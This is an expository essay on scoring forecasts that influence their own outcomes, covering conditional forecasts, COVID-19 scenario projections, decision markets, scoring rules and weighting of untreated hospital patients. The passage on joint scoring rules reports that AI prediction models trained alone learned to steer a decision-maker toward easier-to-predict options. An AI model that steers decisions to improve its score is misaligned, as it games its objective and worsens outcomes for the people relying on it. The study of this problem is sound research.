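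Chan's standard of honesty also differs from a fixed point. In the flooded town, a forecaster who had to report the chance as it stood before anyone reacted would say 60%, and the chance would fall to 30% once people reacted. Whoever designs the audit has to decide which of the two numbers the forecaster should give the public.

### Accuracy and usefulness

The most accurate forecast may be a poor warning. In the flooded town, publishing 40% is accurate and leaves a 40% chance of a flood. Publishing 60% is wrong by 30 points but leaves a 30% chance, and publishing 100% leaves only a 10% chance. If the town acts only when the forecast passes a threshold, a forecaster who publishes 5% because they expect the town to act ensures that it does nothing.

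Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue that a pandemic model can succeed through its influence on events as well as through predictive accuracy. Influence is reasonable as a second standard, but it cannot replace accuracy, because then any exaggeration that frightened people into acting would count as a good forecast. Exaggeration also loses its effect over time. If the townspeople learn to discount the forecaster and react half as strongly, publishing 60% leaves a 45% chance of a flood, compared with 40% under an accurate forecast they trusted.

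A forecast at the fixed point can also hide what the forecaster believes about the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% and expects nobody to react will publish 40%. So will someone who thinks the risk is 60% but expects the town to raise its banks and lower it to 40%. If floods strike four such towns in ten, both forecasters score equally well, although they disagree about whether the banks need raising. Perdomo notes that a forecaster who influences events like this can look like someone who merely predicts them well.

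Publishing a forecast can turn its success into evidence against the theory behind it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an analyst who predicts the winner of a three-voter election. Without an announcement, that candidate's victory is three times as likely if the analyst's theory is true as if it is false. In one version, announcing the prediction makes the victory only three-quarters as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The two flood forecasters could reveal their disagreement by stating separate risks for a town that raises its banks and one that does not. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines this kind of conditional forecast.

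## Stating the forecast conditional on what people do

A forecaster can publish two probabilities of harm, 60% if the town does nothing and 5% if it acts. Both are correct whatever the town does, because the forecast influences whether the town acts but doesn't change either figure. No single probability is correct for a town that acts only on a forecast of 50% or more, since a forecast that high lowers the risk to 5% and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%.

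In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij give a simplified example from COVID-19. Officials impose social distancing if the forecaster puts the chance of a surge in cases above 50%. A surge always comes without distancing and never comes with it. Here too, any one probability the forecaster gives for a surge will be wrong, but the forecaster can publish two, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Officials then choose distancing, no surge follows, and both figures are correct.

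An unconditional forecast mixes the two figures. If the town acts with probability w, the chance of harm is

0.05w + 0.6(1 − w)

and publishing a forecast changes only w. The same arithmetic applies to scenario projections. As Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, point out, a set of scenarios becomes an ordinary forecast once someone gives each one a probability, provided that together they cover the important uncertainties.

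### When conditioning works

Conditioning removes the self-defeat only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it names. Theorem 1 of Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij shows that a forecaster who knows which things influence which, but not how strongly, can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the named response blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. If some path bypasses the response, the proof constructs a case in which the outcome always differs from the published forecast. In other cases a correct forecast may still exist, but the forecaster must again look for a fixed point.

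Suppose a forecaster conditions only on whether the government orders people to stay at home. Without an order, the chance of a surge is 90% if people carry on as usual, but a frightening forecast keeps enough of them at home to cut it to 60%. A forecast of "90% without an order" is then too high, even though its condition was met. The forecaster can correct this by extending the condition to "no order, and people go out as much as they did last month". The theorem allows this because the response can include several actions.

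But a broad condition, like the one in the Ebola projection, may never be met. A forecaster therefore has to choose between taking that risk and using a narrow condition, which leaves other ways for the forecast to affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij concede that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

Forecasting a different outcome sometimes reduces the number of conditions needed. Residents who read a flood forecast may put sandbags at their doors, which reduces the damage to houses but doesn't affect whether the river overtops its banks. A forecast of overtopping therefore needs a condition about the banks but not about the sandbags.

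### Defining "no action"

The condition "if nobody acts" is too vague to score. A usable condition specifies the actors, the measures, the level of each measure, the date by which it has to be in place, and whether action already under way counts. For the town, the forecast might read: "If the council keeps maintaining the river banks as it does now but has not raised them by at least half a metre by 1 October, the river has a 60% chance of overtopping them this winter." In the spring, a scorer can check whether the condition held.

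Which actors to name depends on who will use the forecast. Runge and colleagues note that a decision for one organization is an uncertainty for another. The CDC decides whether to recommend a vaccine, while a hospital can only guess how many people will take it. A forecast for the CDC should therefore be conditional on the recommendation, while a forecast for the hospital can include the chance that the CDC makes it. A factor can also change from a decision to an uncertainty over time. Runge and colleagues classed vaccination and restrictions as decisions in scenarios from early 2021, but as uncertainties by May, when health agencies seemed somewhat resigned to what individuals chose to do.

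*Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021), which projected the American epidemic from April to September 2021, defines the level and date carefully. It combines official mandates and what people actually did into a single measure of adherence to precautions such as distancing and masks. Each modelling team estimated adherence in March 2021, then reduced it in a straight line from April until it was either 50% or 80% lower in September. This is much more precise than "if restrictions are eased", but because each team made its own estimate of the March level, an outsider would struggle to establish later whether adherence had really halved.

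A forecast can change greatly depending on whether it includes action already under way. The first set of scenarios from the same project, designed in December 2020, included one with no vaccination, although regulators had already approved a vaccine and factories were making it. According to Runge and colleagues, the designers didn't expect this to happen, but wanted a baseline for measuring the benefit of vaccination. A scenario with no vaccination beyond what was already planned would have given a very different forecast, and a reader who confused the two would have badly misjudged what further effort could achieve.

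*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing two figures, one assuming that people respond to the risk and one assuming that they don't. It suggests that some of the wide disagreement about risks from AI comes from unstated assumptions, since some people assume strict regulation and heavy spending on safety while others don't. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 50% may disagree only about how governments and companies will respond to it.

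### Seeing no action and withholding it

"The chance of harm if nobody acts" has two meanings, even when the forecaster has defined "acts" precisely. It can mean the rate of harm in the cases where nobody acted, or the rate there would be if nobody acted in any case. These differ because people tend to act where they see danger. Governments close schools when they expect storms, so the days when schools stay open have little storm damage.

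Suppose 1,000 towns lie on rivers and half of them show danger signs, such as waterlogged soil upstream. If nobody acted, 50% of the towns with danger signs would suffer serious harm, as would 10% of the others. People act in 90% of the towns with danger signs and in 10% of the others.

| Towns | Act | Don't act | Harmed among those that don't act | Harmed if action were withheld from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
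| 500 with danger signs | 450 | 50 | 25 | 250 |
| 500 without danger signs | 50 | 450 | 45 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 70 (14%) | 300 (30%) |

If nobody acted in any town, 30% of towns would suffer harm. Among the 500 towns where nobody does act, only 14% suffer harm, because nine in ten of them had no danger signs. A minister who relied on the 14% when deciding whether to abolish flood protection would expect 140 harmed towns and get 300.

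The same confusion can make a useful response look harmful. Suppose acting halves the risk, to 25% in towns with danger signs and 5% in the others. Of the 500 towns that act, 115 (23%) suffer harm, compared with 14% of those that don't.

A scorer has to know which meaning the forecaster intended. If a forecaster says 30%, meaning the rate if no action were taken, and the scorer checks this against the towns that did nothing, the expected Brier score is 0.146. A forecast of 14% would score better, at 0.120. The scorer would penalise the first forecaster for answering a different question, even though the answer was correct and the minister needed it.

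Another defect of the 14% figure is that the forecast can change it. Suppose an alarming forecast persuades people to act in 98% of the towns with danger signs and in half of the others. That leaves 260 towns where nobody acts, only 10 of them with danger signs, and the rate of harm across the 260 is 11.5%. The forecast affected the outcome only by prompting action, but it still lowered the figure for towns that don't act by changing which towns those were. This is why Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij also require that nothing unaccounted for influences both the response and the outcome. The figure for withheld action stays at 30%.

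The forecaster can fix this by including the danger signs in the condition. The forecast might say that without action the risk is 50% for a town with danger signs and 10% for a town without them. Within each group, the two meanings give the same risk, and the alarming forecast changes neither number. In an appendix, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij extend their theorem to forecasts that depend on observed features of the case as well as on the response. The fix works only if the forecaster has recorded every danger sign that people acted on. If a mayor also acted because of a crack in the flood wall that the forecaster hadn't recorded, the two meanings give different risks again.

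### Scenarios at scale

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which produced the projections that Borchering and colleagues reported, is probably the largest attempt to make and evaluate such forecasts during an epidemic. From February 2021 to November 2022, it released 14 rounds of projections of weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, each extending 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Four to nine modelling teams took part in each round.

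After the first round, the hub arranged its four scenarios in a two-by-two table. The rows might be high and low vaccination, and the columns a more and a less transmissible variant. The hub usually chose each pair of assumptions to *bracket* the true value, meaning that it would fall between them. If the two assumptions are that 70% and 80% of people get vaccinated, actual coverage of 75% is bracketed.

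In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assumptions separately from the models. They could check 19 of the 28 pairs of assumptions against later data, and for 14 of these the true value fell between the two assumed values. For weekly vaccination figures, they required the true value to fall between them in only half of the weeks.

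Howerton and colleagues evaluated the models on weeks in which a scenario was close to reality. They first dropped 79 of the 400 projection weeks because an unforeseen variant already accounted for more than half of infections. On average, such variants reached that level 22 weeks into the projection period. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario or scenarios whose assumptions were closest to what later data showed about vaccination and the virus. This left 292 scenario-weeks, or 31% of the total. Because they compared assumptions rather than results, they avoided the weakness in the CDC's defence of its Ebola model, which relied on a scenario chosen after the case counts were known.

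They then checked how often the true figure fell inside each projection's 95% interval, which should contain it 95% of the time if the scenario's assumptions hold.

| 95% intervals | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined projection | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Typical (median) single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |

The combined projection, which averaged the teams' probabilities after removing the most extreme, was somewhat overconfident. The typical single model was badly overconfident, and its intervals missed more than half the time. Howerton and colleagues had selected these weeks because the measurable assumptions were close to reality, which makes it harder to blame the misses on conditions that didn't hold.

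The combined projection's errors, measured by a score that also penalises wide intervals, were 39% to 58% smaller than those of a simple forecast that current levels would continue. They were larger than those of a separate project's four-week forecasts, which could usually draw on newer data. The central projection identified only 24% of the increases, which is the hub's worst weakness for anyone who wants a warning.

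### The response nobody could measure

Howerton and colleagues could not assess how realistic the hub's scenarios for public restrictions were. Data existed on government policies and people's movements, but the researchers found no good source on how well people complied and how well the measures worked, in the detail the scenarios required. They therefore treated every restriction scenario as realistic and, when two scenarios remained for the same week, gave them equal weight.

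This gap is serious because restrictions and private caution are the responses that an alarming forecast is most likely to change within weeks. For example, all four scenarios in the projections by Borchering and colleagues had cases rising through May 2021, but national cases were already stable or falling when they published on 14 May. Howerton and colleagues judged the projected wave too long and too large. The models may have been sound if Americans remained more cautious than the scenarios assumed, but they probably exaggerated the danger if people relaxed as assumed. Vaccination makes the error harder to explain, because coverage fell between the two assumed levels in only 3 of the 26 weeks. Nobody measured adherence well enough to say how much of the error came from the models.

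A conditional forecast is easier to score when someone records how people responded. Two later rounds of scenarios helped officials decide to recommend COVID-19 boosters to a wide range of ages from September 2022. A scorer can compare the uptake those scenarios assumed with the number of doses people received. Runge and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider choosing assumptions that can eventually be measured, though they warn that the effect of public restrictions may be impossible to measure even afterwards.

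### Separating a bad model from an unmet condition

Even when a scorer can measure the response, it rarely matches a scenario exactly. Two of the hub's evaluators later returned to the problem. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and reality into two parts. Let M(x) be the model's projection for response x, T(x) what would truly happen under that response, and x* the response people actually made. Then

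M(x) − T(x*) = [M(x) − T(x)] + [T(x) − T(x*)]

The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the effect of people responding differently than the scenario assumed. The two can cancel out. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions if half the population gets vaccinated. Only 40% do, and hospitals admit 100,000 people. The projection matches the outcome, but if half had been vaccinated, there would have been only 80,000 admissions, so the model was 20,000 too high.

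Scoring only the closest scenario, as the 2023 evaluation did, leaves out the scenario on the other side of what happened. To test the effect, Howerton and Lessler simulated epidemics in 50 imaginary places, where they knew what would happen at every level of vaccination. The models made projections for 30% and 50% coverage, and actual coverage fell between the two. Scoring the closest scenario gave biased estimates of the models' errors in both scenarios. Howerton and Lessler now advise using that method only when nothing better is available.

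Howerton and Lessler tested two alternatives. The first is to rerun each model with people's actual response, calculate its error in each place, and work out how the error changes with the response. This recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 tests, but it depends on modellers rerunning their models without using what they have learned since. The second is to use differences between places to estimate what would have happened under each scenario, and compare the projections with those estimates. It succeeded in 10 of 20 tests. They still prefer the second in most cases, because it can use established methods for estimating causal effects and doesn't need a rerun.

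Both results are probably too favourable. The simulation assigned vaccination levels at random, so no place vaccinated more because it was in greater danger. In the river towns example, this link between danger and action caused the gap between 14% and 30%. Howerton and Lessler list independence between the response and the model's error among the assumptions of the first method, but it may well not hold in a real epidemic.

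They also recommend that forecasters write the evaluation plan when they design the scenarios. This would stop a forecaster from deciding afterwards which assumptions were part of the condition and which were part of the model. A wrong guess about vaccine effectiveness, for example, counts as an error only if it was part of the model.

### Testing the branch that happened

*What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* criticises modellers for typically projecting what would happen without new policies but not what would happen with them. Once governments had adopted the policies, nobody could test the projections. This criticism doesn't apply to the hub, but it is fair wherever a modeller published only the projection without new policies. If a modeller also publishes a projection with the policies, a scorer can check it against what happens after governments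 adopt them.

A reconstruction of the French epidemic shows how useful that check can be. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict, from pre-pandemic diaries of people's daily contacts, which contacts each person would keep under given restrictions. An epidemic model then converted those contacts into hospital admissions. They made four-week forecasts starting from each of 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020. When they assumed that policy would stay the same, the largest errors came from forecasts that spanned the start of the second national lockdown. When they instead used the policies France later adopted, the average error was 2.8% at one week and 21.7% at four.

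This test was done in hindsight, and the language model may have learned about the French epidemic in training, although Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease. They also estimated that if France had kept its late-October measures instead of locking down, admissions over the following four weeks would have been 45.8% higher. As they acknowledge, accuracy under the policies France adopted can't directly validate that figure.

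Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for every response that could follow its publication, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the responses that could not. In their social-distancing example, a forecaster could lower the no-distancing figure from 100% to 60% and officials would still choose distancing, so no outcome would reveal the mistake. Conditioning makes a correct forecast possible, but it doesn't give the forecaster a reason to be careful about responses that won't happen.

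### Forecasting a shorter period

A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by looking only a short way ahead. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected forecasts from 13 teams between October and December 2020 and published their evaluation plan before the first forecast. They concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, a period in which new restrictions have less time to affect the outcome. An unconditional forecast over such a period can be scored in the ordinary way, as with the Ebola figure published a week before the date it referred to.

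The German results show why they set the limit there. On 19 October, several models correctly forecast that cases would keep rising. Partway through the four-week period, the curve flattened, presumably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules. Deaths were easier to forecast. Several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases they did so only over shorter periods. Deaths lag infections, so when a new restriction begins, many of the people who will die in the next few weeks have already caught the virus.

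The two-week boundary is approximate. In the week ending 7 November, German cases rose more slowly than almost every model had predicted, and Bracher and colleagues note that laboratories may have been running out of testing capacity. Short forecasts also leave little time to act. Two weeks' notice is enough for a hospital to postpone operations, but not for a government to vaccinate a country or raise a river's banks.

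## Scoring a conditional forecast when only one branch happens

The forecaster gives the town a 60% chance of a flood this winter if it does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, but only one of these forecasts can be tested. If the town acts and the 5% forecast is accurate, the expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. It would be the same if the forecaster had published 20% or 99% for doing nothing, so the forecaster isn't penalized if the 60% forecast that persuaded the town to act was wrong.

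### How a false forecast can pay

A false forecast can improve the forecaster's score. Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) gives the standard example, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij adapt to the Brier score. In a flood version of the example, a town can afford either to raise its riverbanks, which has a 50% chance of keeping it dry, or to dredge the river, which has a 25% chance. The council picks whichever option the forecaster rates higher.

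| Forecast for banks | Forecast for dredging | Council's choice | Chance of staying dry | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | Banks | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | Dredging | 25% | 0.19 |

The lie improves the forecaster's score and halves the town's chance of staying dry. This is another case of steering, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. Nothing exposes the lie, because the dredging forecast was accurate and nobody finds out how well the banks would have worked.

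With a no-action forecast, the same incentive can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a storm has a 20% chance of killing someone if people stay and a 1% chance if they leave, and the council orders an evacuation only if the forecast shows that leaving would reduce the risk by at least 30 percentage points. An honest forecaster prompts no evacuation and expects a score of 0.16. A forecaster who claims a 40% risk for staying prompts an evacuation and expects a score of 0.01. If nobody dies, this forecaster can credit the evacuation, and no outcome can contradict the 40% claim because people didn't stay.

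### Why ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent it

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike, as the Brier score does, can guarantee both the right choice and an honest forecast for it.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij proved a broader result about ordinary scoring rules, which use only the outcome and the forecast for the response that took place. Apart from trivial rules, such as one that gives everybody the same score, none of these rewards correct forecasts for every way people might react. This holds even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the named response, so that a correct conditional forecast exists.

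A forecaster may even gain by misreporting the forecast that gets scored. Suppose the council prefers dredging because it is cheaper, and will dredge if the forecaster gives it at least a 30% chance of success. If the forecaster honestly says 25%, the council raises the banks and the forecaster's expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 30%, the council dredges. The result of dredging is easier to predict, so the expected score improves to 0.19, even after the five-point error adds 0.0025.

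The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reaction. A scorer can still do better by knowing how the decision-maker will choose, by using more than one outcome, or by comparing several forecasters. Each of the remedies below uses at least one of these.

### Voiding the question

The simplest policy is to cancel a question when its condition fails, so the no-action forecast isn't scored if the town acts. This protects a forecaster whose warning people heeded, whether the warning was sound or exaggerated. Suppose the town is 95% likely to act, and a forecaster says the no-action risk is 90% when it is really 60%. The forecaster expects a penalty of 0.09 for exaggerating if the town doesn't act, but that happens only one time in twenty, so the average penalty is 0.0045.

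The economist Robin Hanson built voiding into his 1999 proposal for decision markets, in which traders bet on the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit this. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher market estimate of making a profit. The estimates are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is only one-third and that the wind estimate is right. If the trader corrects only the solar estimate, the company chooses wind, the organiser voids the solar market, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader collects the reward for correcting the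 solar estimate.

Even when every trader is honest, the price of such a bet reflects the risk in cases where nobody acted, not the risk if action were withheld. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (futarchy is Hanson's proposal to choose policies using markets in such bets) describes a bet on whether a random person will die, which counts only if that person has high vitamin D. Traders should expect a lower risk of death under that condition even if vitamin D does nothing, because people with high levels tend to be richer and thinner.

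### Choosing partly at random

Chen and colleagues fix the incentive by having the decision-maker draw an option at random, with every option given some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker then divides the forecaster's score by the chance that the drawn option had, a method called *inverse probability weighting*. If the town has a 5% chance of doing nothing, the score for the no-action forecast is multiplied by 20 when that branch comes up, which makes up for the times when the forecast goes untested.

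Suppose the council choosing between banks and dredging gives the better-rated option a 95% chance and the other 5%. The weights cancel these chances, so the expected score is the sum of the scores for the two forecasts. An honest forecaster expects 0.25 + 0.19, or 0.44. One who says 20% for the banks expects 0.34 + 0.19, or 0.53, which is worse. Steering the council no longer helps, because both forecasts count in full whichever option it favours. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students who know that any question might be marked, and that the less likely ones carry more weight, have no reason to neglect those questions.

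The decision-maker must know the probability of choosing each option and be willing to take any of them. The scorer must also use the weights, because the theorem of Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij still applies to random choices without them. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can't give this full incentive for honesty if any option has no chance of being chosen.

Leaving the decision to a lottery is a severe demand when the harm is a disaster. In the town with a 60% flood risk if it does nothing and 5% if it acts, a 5% chance of doing nothing raises the overall risk from 5% to 7.75%. The council could cut the chance of inaction to one in a thousand, but then the score for the no-action forecast would be multiplied by a thousand on the rare occasions when the council did nothing. Chen and colleagues concede that a decision-maker's promise to risk a bad option may not be credible.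 They also note that forecasters need only believe in the lottery, which suggests that a council could bluff, though probably not for long if it never left a town unprotected.

Weighting also rewards honesty only on average. Suppose the draw leaves the town unprotected. A forecaster who honestly said 60% scores 3.2 if the river floods and 7.2 if it doesn't, while one who exaggerated to 90% scores 0.2 if it floods and 16.2 if it doesn't. The exaggerator beats the honest forecaster 60% of the time, so a scorer needs many such draws to tell them apart. Researchers can sometimes avoid the random draw by weighting existing records, such as those of patients whom doctors happened not to treat.

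### Estimating the error over many cases

Steering the outcome improves the Brier score by making the event more predictable, without making the forecast more accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij therefore propose scoring only an estimate of the forecast's squared error.

The estimate requires repeated cases. Let f be the forecast for one response, n the number of cases in which people responded that way, and h the share of those cases in which harm occurred. The estimated squared error is

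(h − f)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term allows for the squared gap that chance alone would produce. Suppose 40 towns act on a forecast of 5%, and four of them flood. The observed rate is 10%, so the squared gap is 0.0025. Subtracting the allowance for chance, 0.0023, leaves the forecaster a penalty of only 0.0002. The ordinary Brier score for these towns would be 0.09, nearly all of it because floods are unpredictable.

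Under this method, the forecaster who lied about the banks gains nothing from the switch to dredging, because an honest forecaster would also have an expected error of zero. But the method penalises a false no-action forecast only if some towns do nothing. In that case it has an advantage over weighting, because the scorer doesn't need to know how likely each town was to act. The estimate will still be misleading, though, if those towns did nothing because they were safer.

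With one case, the formula is undefined because n − 1 is zero. With two, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the score would be mostly noise. The remedy therefore works much better for river floods or seasonal influenza than for a danger that can happen only once.

### Paying the forecaster by the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead consider how to pay an expert whose recommendation the decision-maker will always follow. They propose giving the expert a share in the result. For example, an engineer who receives a bonus if the town stays dry, minus a share of the cost of protection, does best by recommending whatever serves the town best.

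The town can also learn how well the engineer expects the recommendation to work. Suppose it sells the engineer shares that each pay £1 if the town stays dry, and raises the price as the engineer buys. If the engineer believes the recommended work leaves a 95% chance of staying dry, each share is worth 95p to the engineer, who stops buying when the price reaches that level. The town can then infer from the final price that the engineer puts the flood risk at 5%.

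Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment scheme that always rewards the best recommendation can't also reward accuracy about anything beyond the expected value of following it. If the possible results are no flood, a minor flood and a severe one, the town learns their average value but not the chance of each. Any extra reward for accuracy might tempt the expert to recommend a more predictable option. In their example, the best action has several equally likely results, and another action always leads to a bad one. An expert paid by the Brier score would recommend the second action because its result is certain.

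Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij found a partial solution. If the decision-maker knows that the expected results of any two options differ by at least some amount, an accuracy bonus smaller than that amount can't make a worse option more attractive than a better one. The bonus gives the expert a reason to forecast every detail of the recommended option honestly, but the expert still has no reason to be accurate about the option not taken.

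Payment by result suits disasters well because nobody has to withhold protection. But someone has to put a value on the harm, including deaths, and a bonus due after a long-delayed or very large disaster may be worth little to the expert. When there are several experts, the scheme generally can't let any of them profit from failure, which rules out bets that the protection won't work. It also can't reward experts for changing people's minds. Two experts whose evidence implies the same expected result must receive the same expected payment, even if only one expert's evidence changed the decision.

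### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the reward for steering by using at least two forecasters. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the council towards an easier question, it is easier for the others too, so nobody gains.

In Hudson's basic version, the council takes the most favourable forecast for each option and then picks the best option. Suppose one forecaster says 20% for the banks and the other honestly says 50%. The council still raises the banks, and the liar scores worse, with 0.34 against the rival's 0.25. If both say 20%, the council dredges and they tie, but either could then switch to 50%, bring the council back to the banks and win by 0.09, so the joint lie isn't stable. Hudson proved that with this kind of scoring, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing their report,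 the council makes the right choice and every forecast for that choice is honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition achieves this.

Hudson is mainly interested in AI systems that only make predictions, and the experiments used small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained alone learned to steer the decision-maker's choice. They became more accurate about the chosen option but less accurate across all the options, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained in competition became more accurate on both measures. These results are encouraging, but the proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Experts who warn of disasters often don't, and a council that took the most favourable forecast for every option would judge the option of doing nothing by the most complacent expert's forecast.

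The competition still doesn't score the forecast for the option not taken. Hudson points out that a rival can sometimes punish a very bad forecast for that option by making it look attractive enough for the decision-maker to try. In the town with risks of 60% and 5%, the rival would have to claim that doing nothing carries a risk below 5%. If the council believed this, it would leave the town unprotected. The rival would also do worse on average under the Brier score than a forecaster who had exaggerated the no-action risk to 100%, because the rival's forecast would be at least 55 percentage points too low and the exaggerated one only 40 points too high.

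Another of Hudson's rules makes forecasters honest about every option by having the decision-maker choose an option they disagree about. Real forecasters always disagree slightly, so the choice would be close to random. A third version restricts the random choice to options that the decision-maker would accept knowing the true risks. That excludes catastrophic options but leaves the forecasts for them untested.

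### When the event is single and inaction is unethical

The engineer in the earlier example thinks a dam has a 90% chance of failing if the operator leaves the reservoir full and a 5% chance if the operator lowers it. A lottery with a 5% chance of leaving it full would add more than four percentage points to the risk of failure, and no operator should agree to it. It is also impossible to estimate the error from one dam. Payment by result and competition between forecasters remain usable because they let the operator lower the reservoir every time. Both can give the engineer good reason to recommend lowering it and to report the remaining 5% risk honestly.

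Neither tests the 90% forecast. That hardly matters for the decision to lower the reservoir, which would be right even at 30%, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on a new dam or how far to trust the engineer's next warning. Voiding the no-action question is then the fairest way to keep the record, as long as the scorer treats the voided forecast as untested and not as a success.

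A forecaster who cares about the decision is harder to keep honest. The engineer's firm may hope to build the replacement, or the engineer may be frightened for the people downstream. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) showed that no payment scheme can guarantee truthful forecasts from people with a private interest in the decision. The decision-maker can reduce the manipulation only by paying more or by giving the forecasts less influence over the decision, and the second option makes warnings less effective at saving people.

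The remaining possibility is to score forecasts of something related that the operator's decision doesn't affect. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts about observable proxies for the consequences of each option, so that the decision-maker can always choose the best option and still score every expert. An engineer who believes the dam is 90% likely to fail presumably also expects inspectors to find deep cracks or weak concrete, which they can look for whether or not the reservoir is full. Finding sound concrete would be evidence against the 90% forecast. But the engineer could predict the cracks correctly and still misjudge how much water a cracked dam can hold, which can be tested only on a dam that was left full.

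## Using untreated cases: hospital risk models

Hospitals see thousands of similar patients, and doctors leave some of them untreated, whereas few operators will leave a cracked dam full to test an engineer's forecast. Medical statisticians have used these untreated patients to build the most developed method for scoring forecasts of what will happen if no one acts.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for untreated cases with a model for patients who have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model estimates each patient's chance of dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours. When the estimate is high, doctors give fluids and the steroid hydrocortisone, which may keep the patient's blood pressure up. A hospital that later compares the estimates with the outcomes will find fewer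 cases of low blood pressure than the model predicted and may conclude that the model overestimates the risk. Retraining the model on the new records could be dangerous, because they show high-risk patients doing well but don't show that those patients would have done badly without treatment.

The no-action forecast often determines who gets treatment. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, cite American guidelines that recommend statins for certain middle-aged and older adults whose risk of cardiovascular disease without statins exceeds 7.5%. A scorer has to check forecasts of that risk against records from a population in which many people took statins.

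### Weighting the untreated patients

Suppose a forecaster says that 40% of 1,000 sepsis patients would go into shock if doctors treated none of them. Half the patients are severe cases with a 60% risk when untreated, and half are mild cases with a 20% risk, so the forecast is correct. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, and treatment halves the risk.

| Patients | Treated | Shock among treated | Untreated | Shock among untreated | Shock if nobody were treated |
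|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe | 400 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| 500 mild | 100 | 10 | 400 | 80 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 130 | 500 | 140 (28%) | 400 (40%) |

A scorer who counts every patient who went into shock finds 270 cases, or 27%, and one who looks only at untreated patients gets 28%. Either would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had exaggerated the risk. The second figure is too low because most untreated patients were mild cases.

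The scorer can correct the mix by weighting the untreated patients. Doctors left one in five severe patients untreated, so each of those 100 patients counts five times, representing themselves and four treated patients. Doctors left four in five mild patients untreated, so each of those counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of cases is 60 × 5 + 80 × 1.25, or 400 out of 1,000, which is the correct 40%. Chen and colleagues used the same method, inverse probability weighting, to give forecasters an incentive to be honest. But here treatment wasn't assigned by lottery, so the scorer has to estimate each patient's chance of going untreated from the records.

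As with the river towns, separate forecasts for severe and mild patients would make weights unnecessary, unless doctors also act on something the forecasts leave out, such as a test result that arrives the next day.

Weighting can also change which of two models scores better. Suppose model A gives the true untreated risks, 60% for severe patients and 20% for mild ones. Model B gives 36% and 18%, the rates in the hospital's records, which mix treated and untreated patients.

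| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | All patients, unweighted | Untreated patients, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.218 | 0.200 |
| Model B | 0.189 | 0.229 |

The documentation for ipeval, a software package that implements the weighting method, includes a simulated case with the same reversal. The model with the better ordinary Brier score, 0.197 against 0.208, implies that a beneficial treatment harms patients and that nobody should receive it. When the package estimates the scores as if nobody had been treated, that model scores worse, 0.208 against 0.194.

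### Following patients over time

Patients start treatment at different times, and *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) sets out a procedure that allows for this. The scorer starts with the treatment strategy that the forecast assumed, such as never starting treatment during the next five years, and follows each patient only for as long as the patient keeps to it. Someone who starts treatment after two years contributes only those two untreated years, and someone who starts on the first day contributes nothing.

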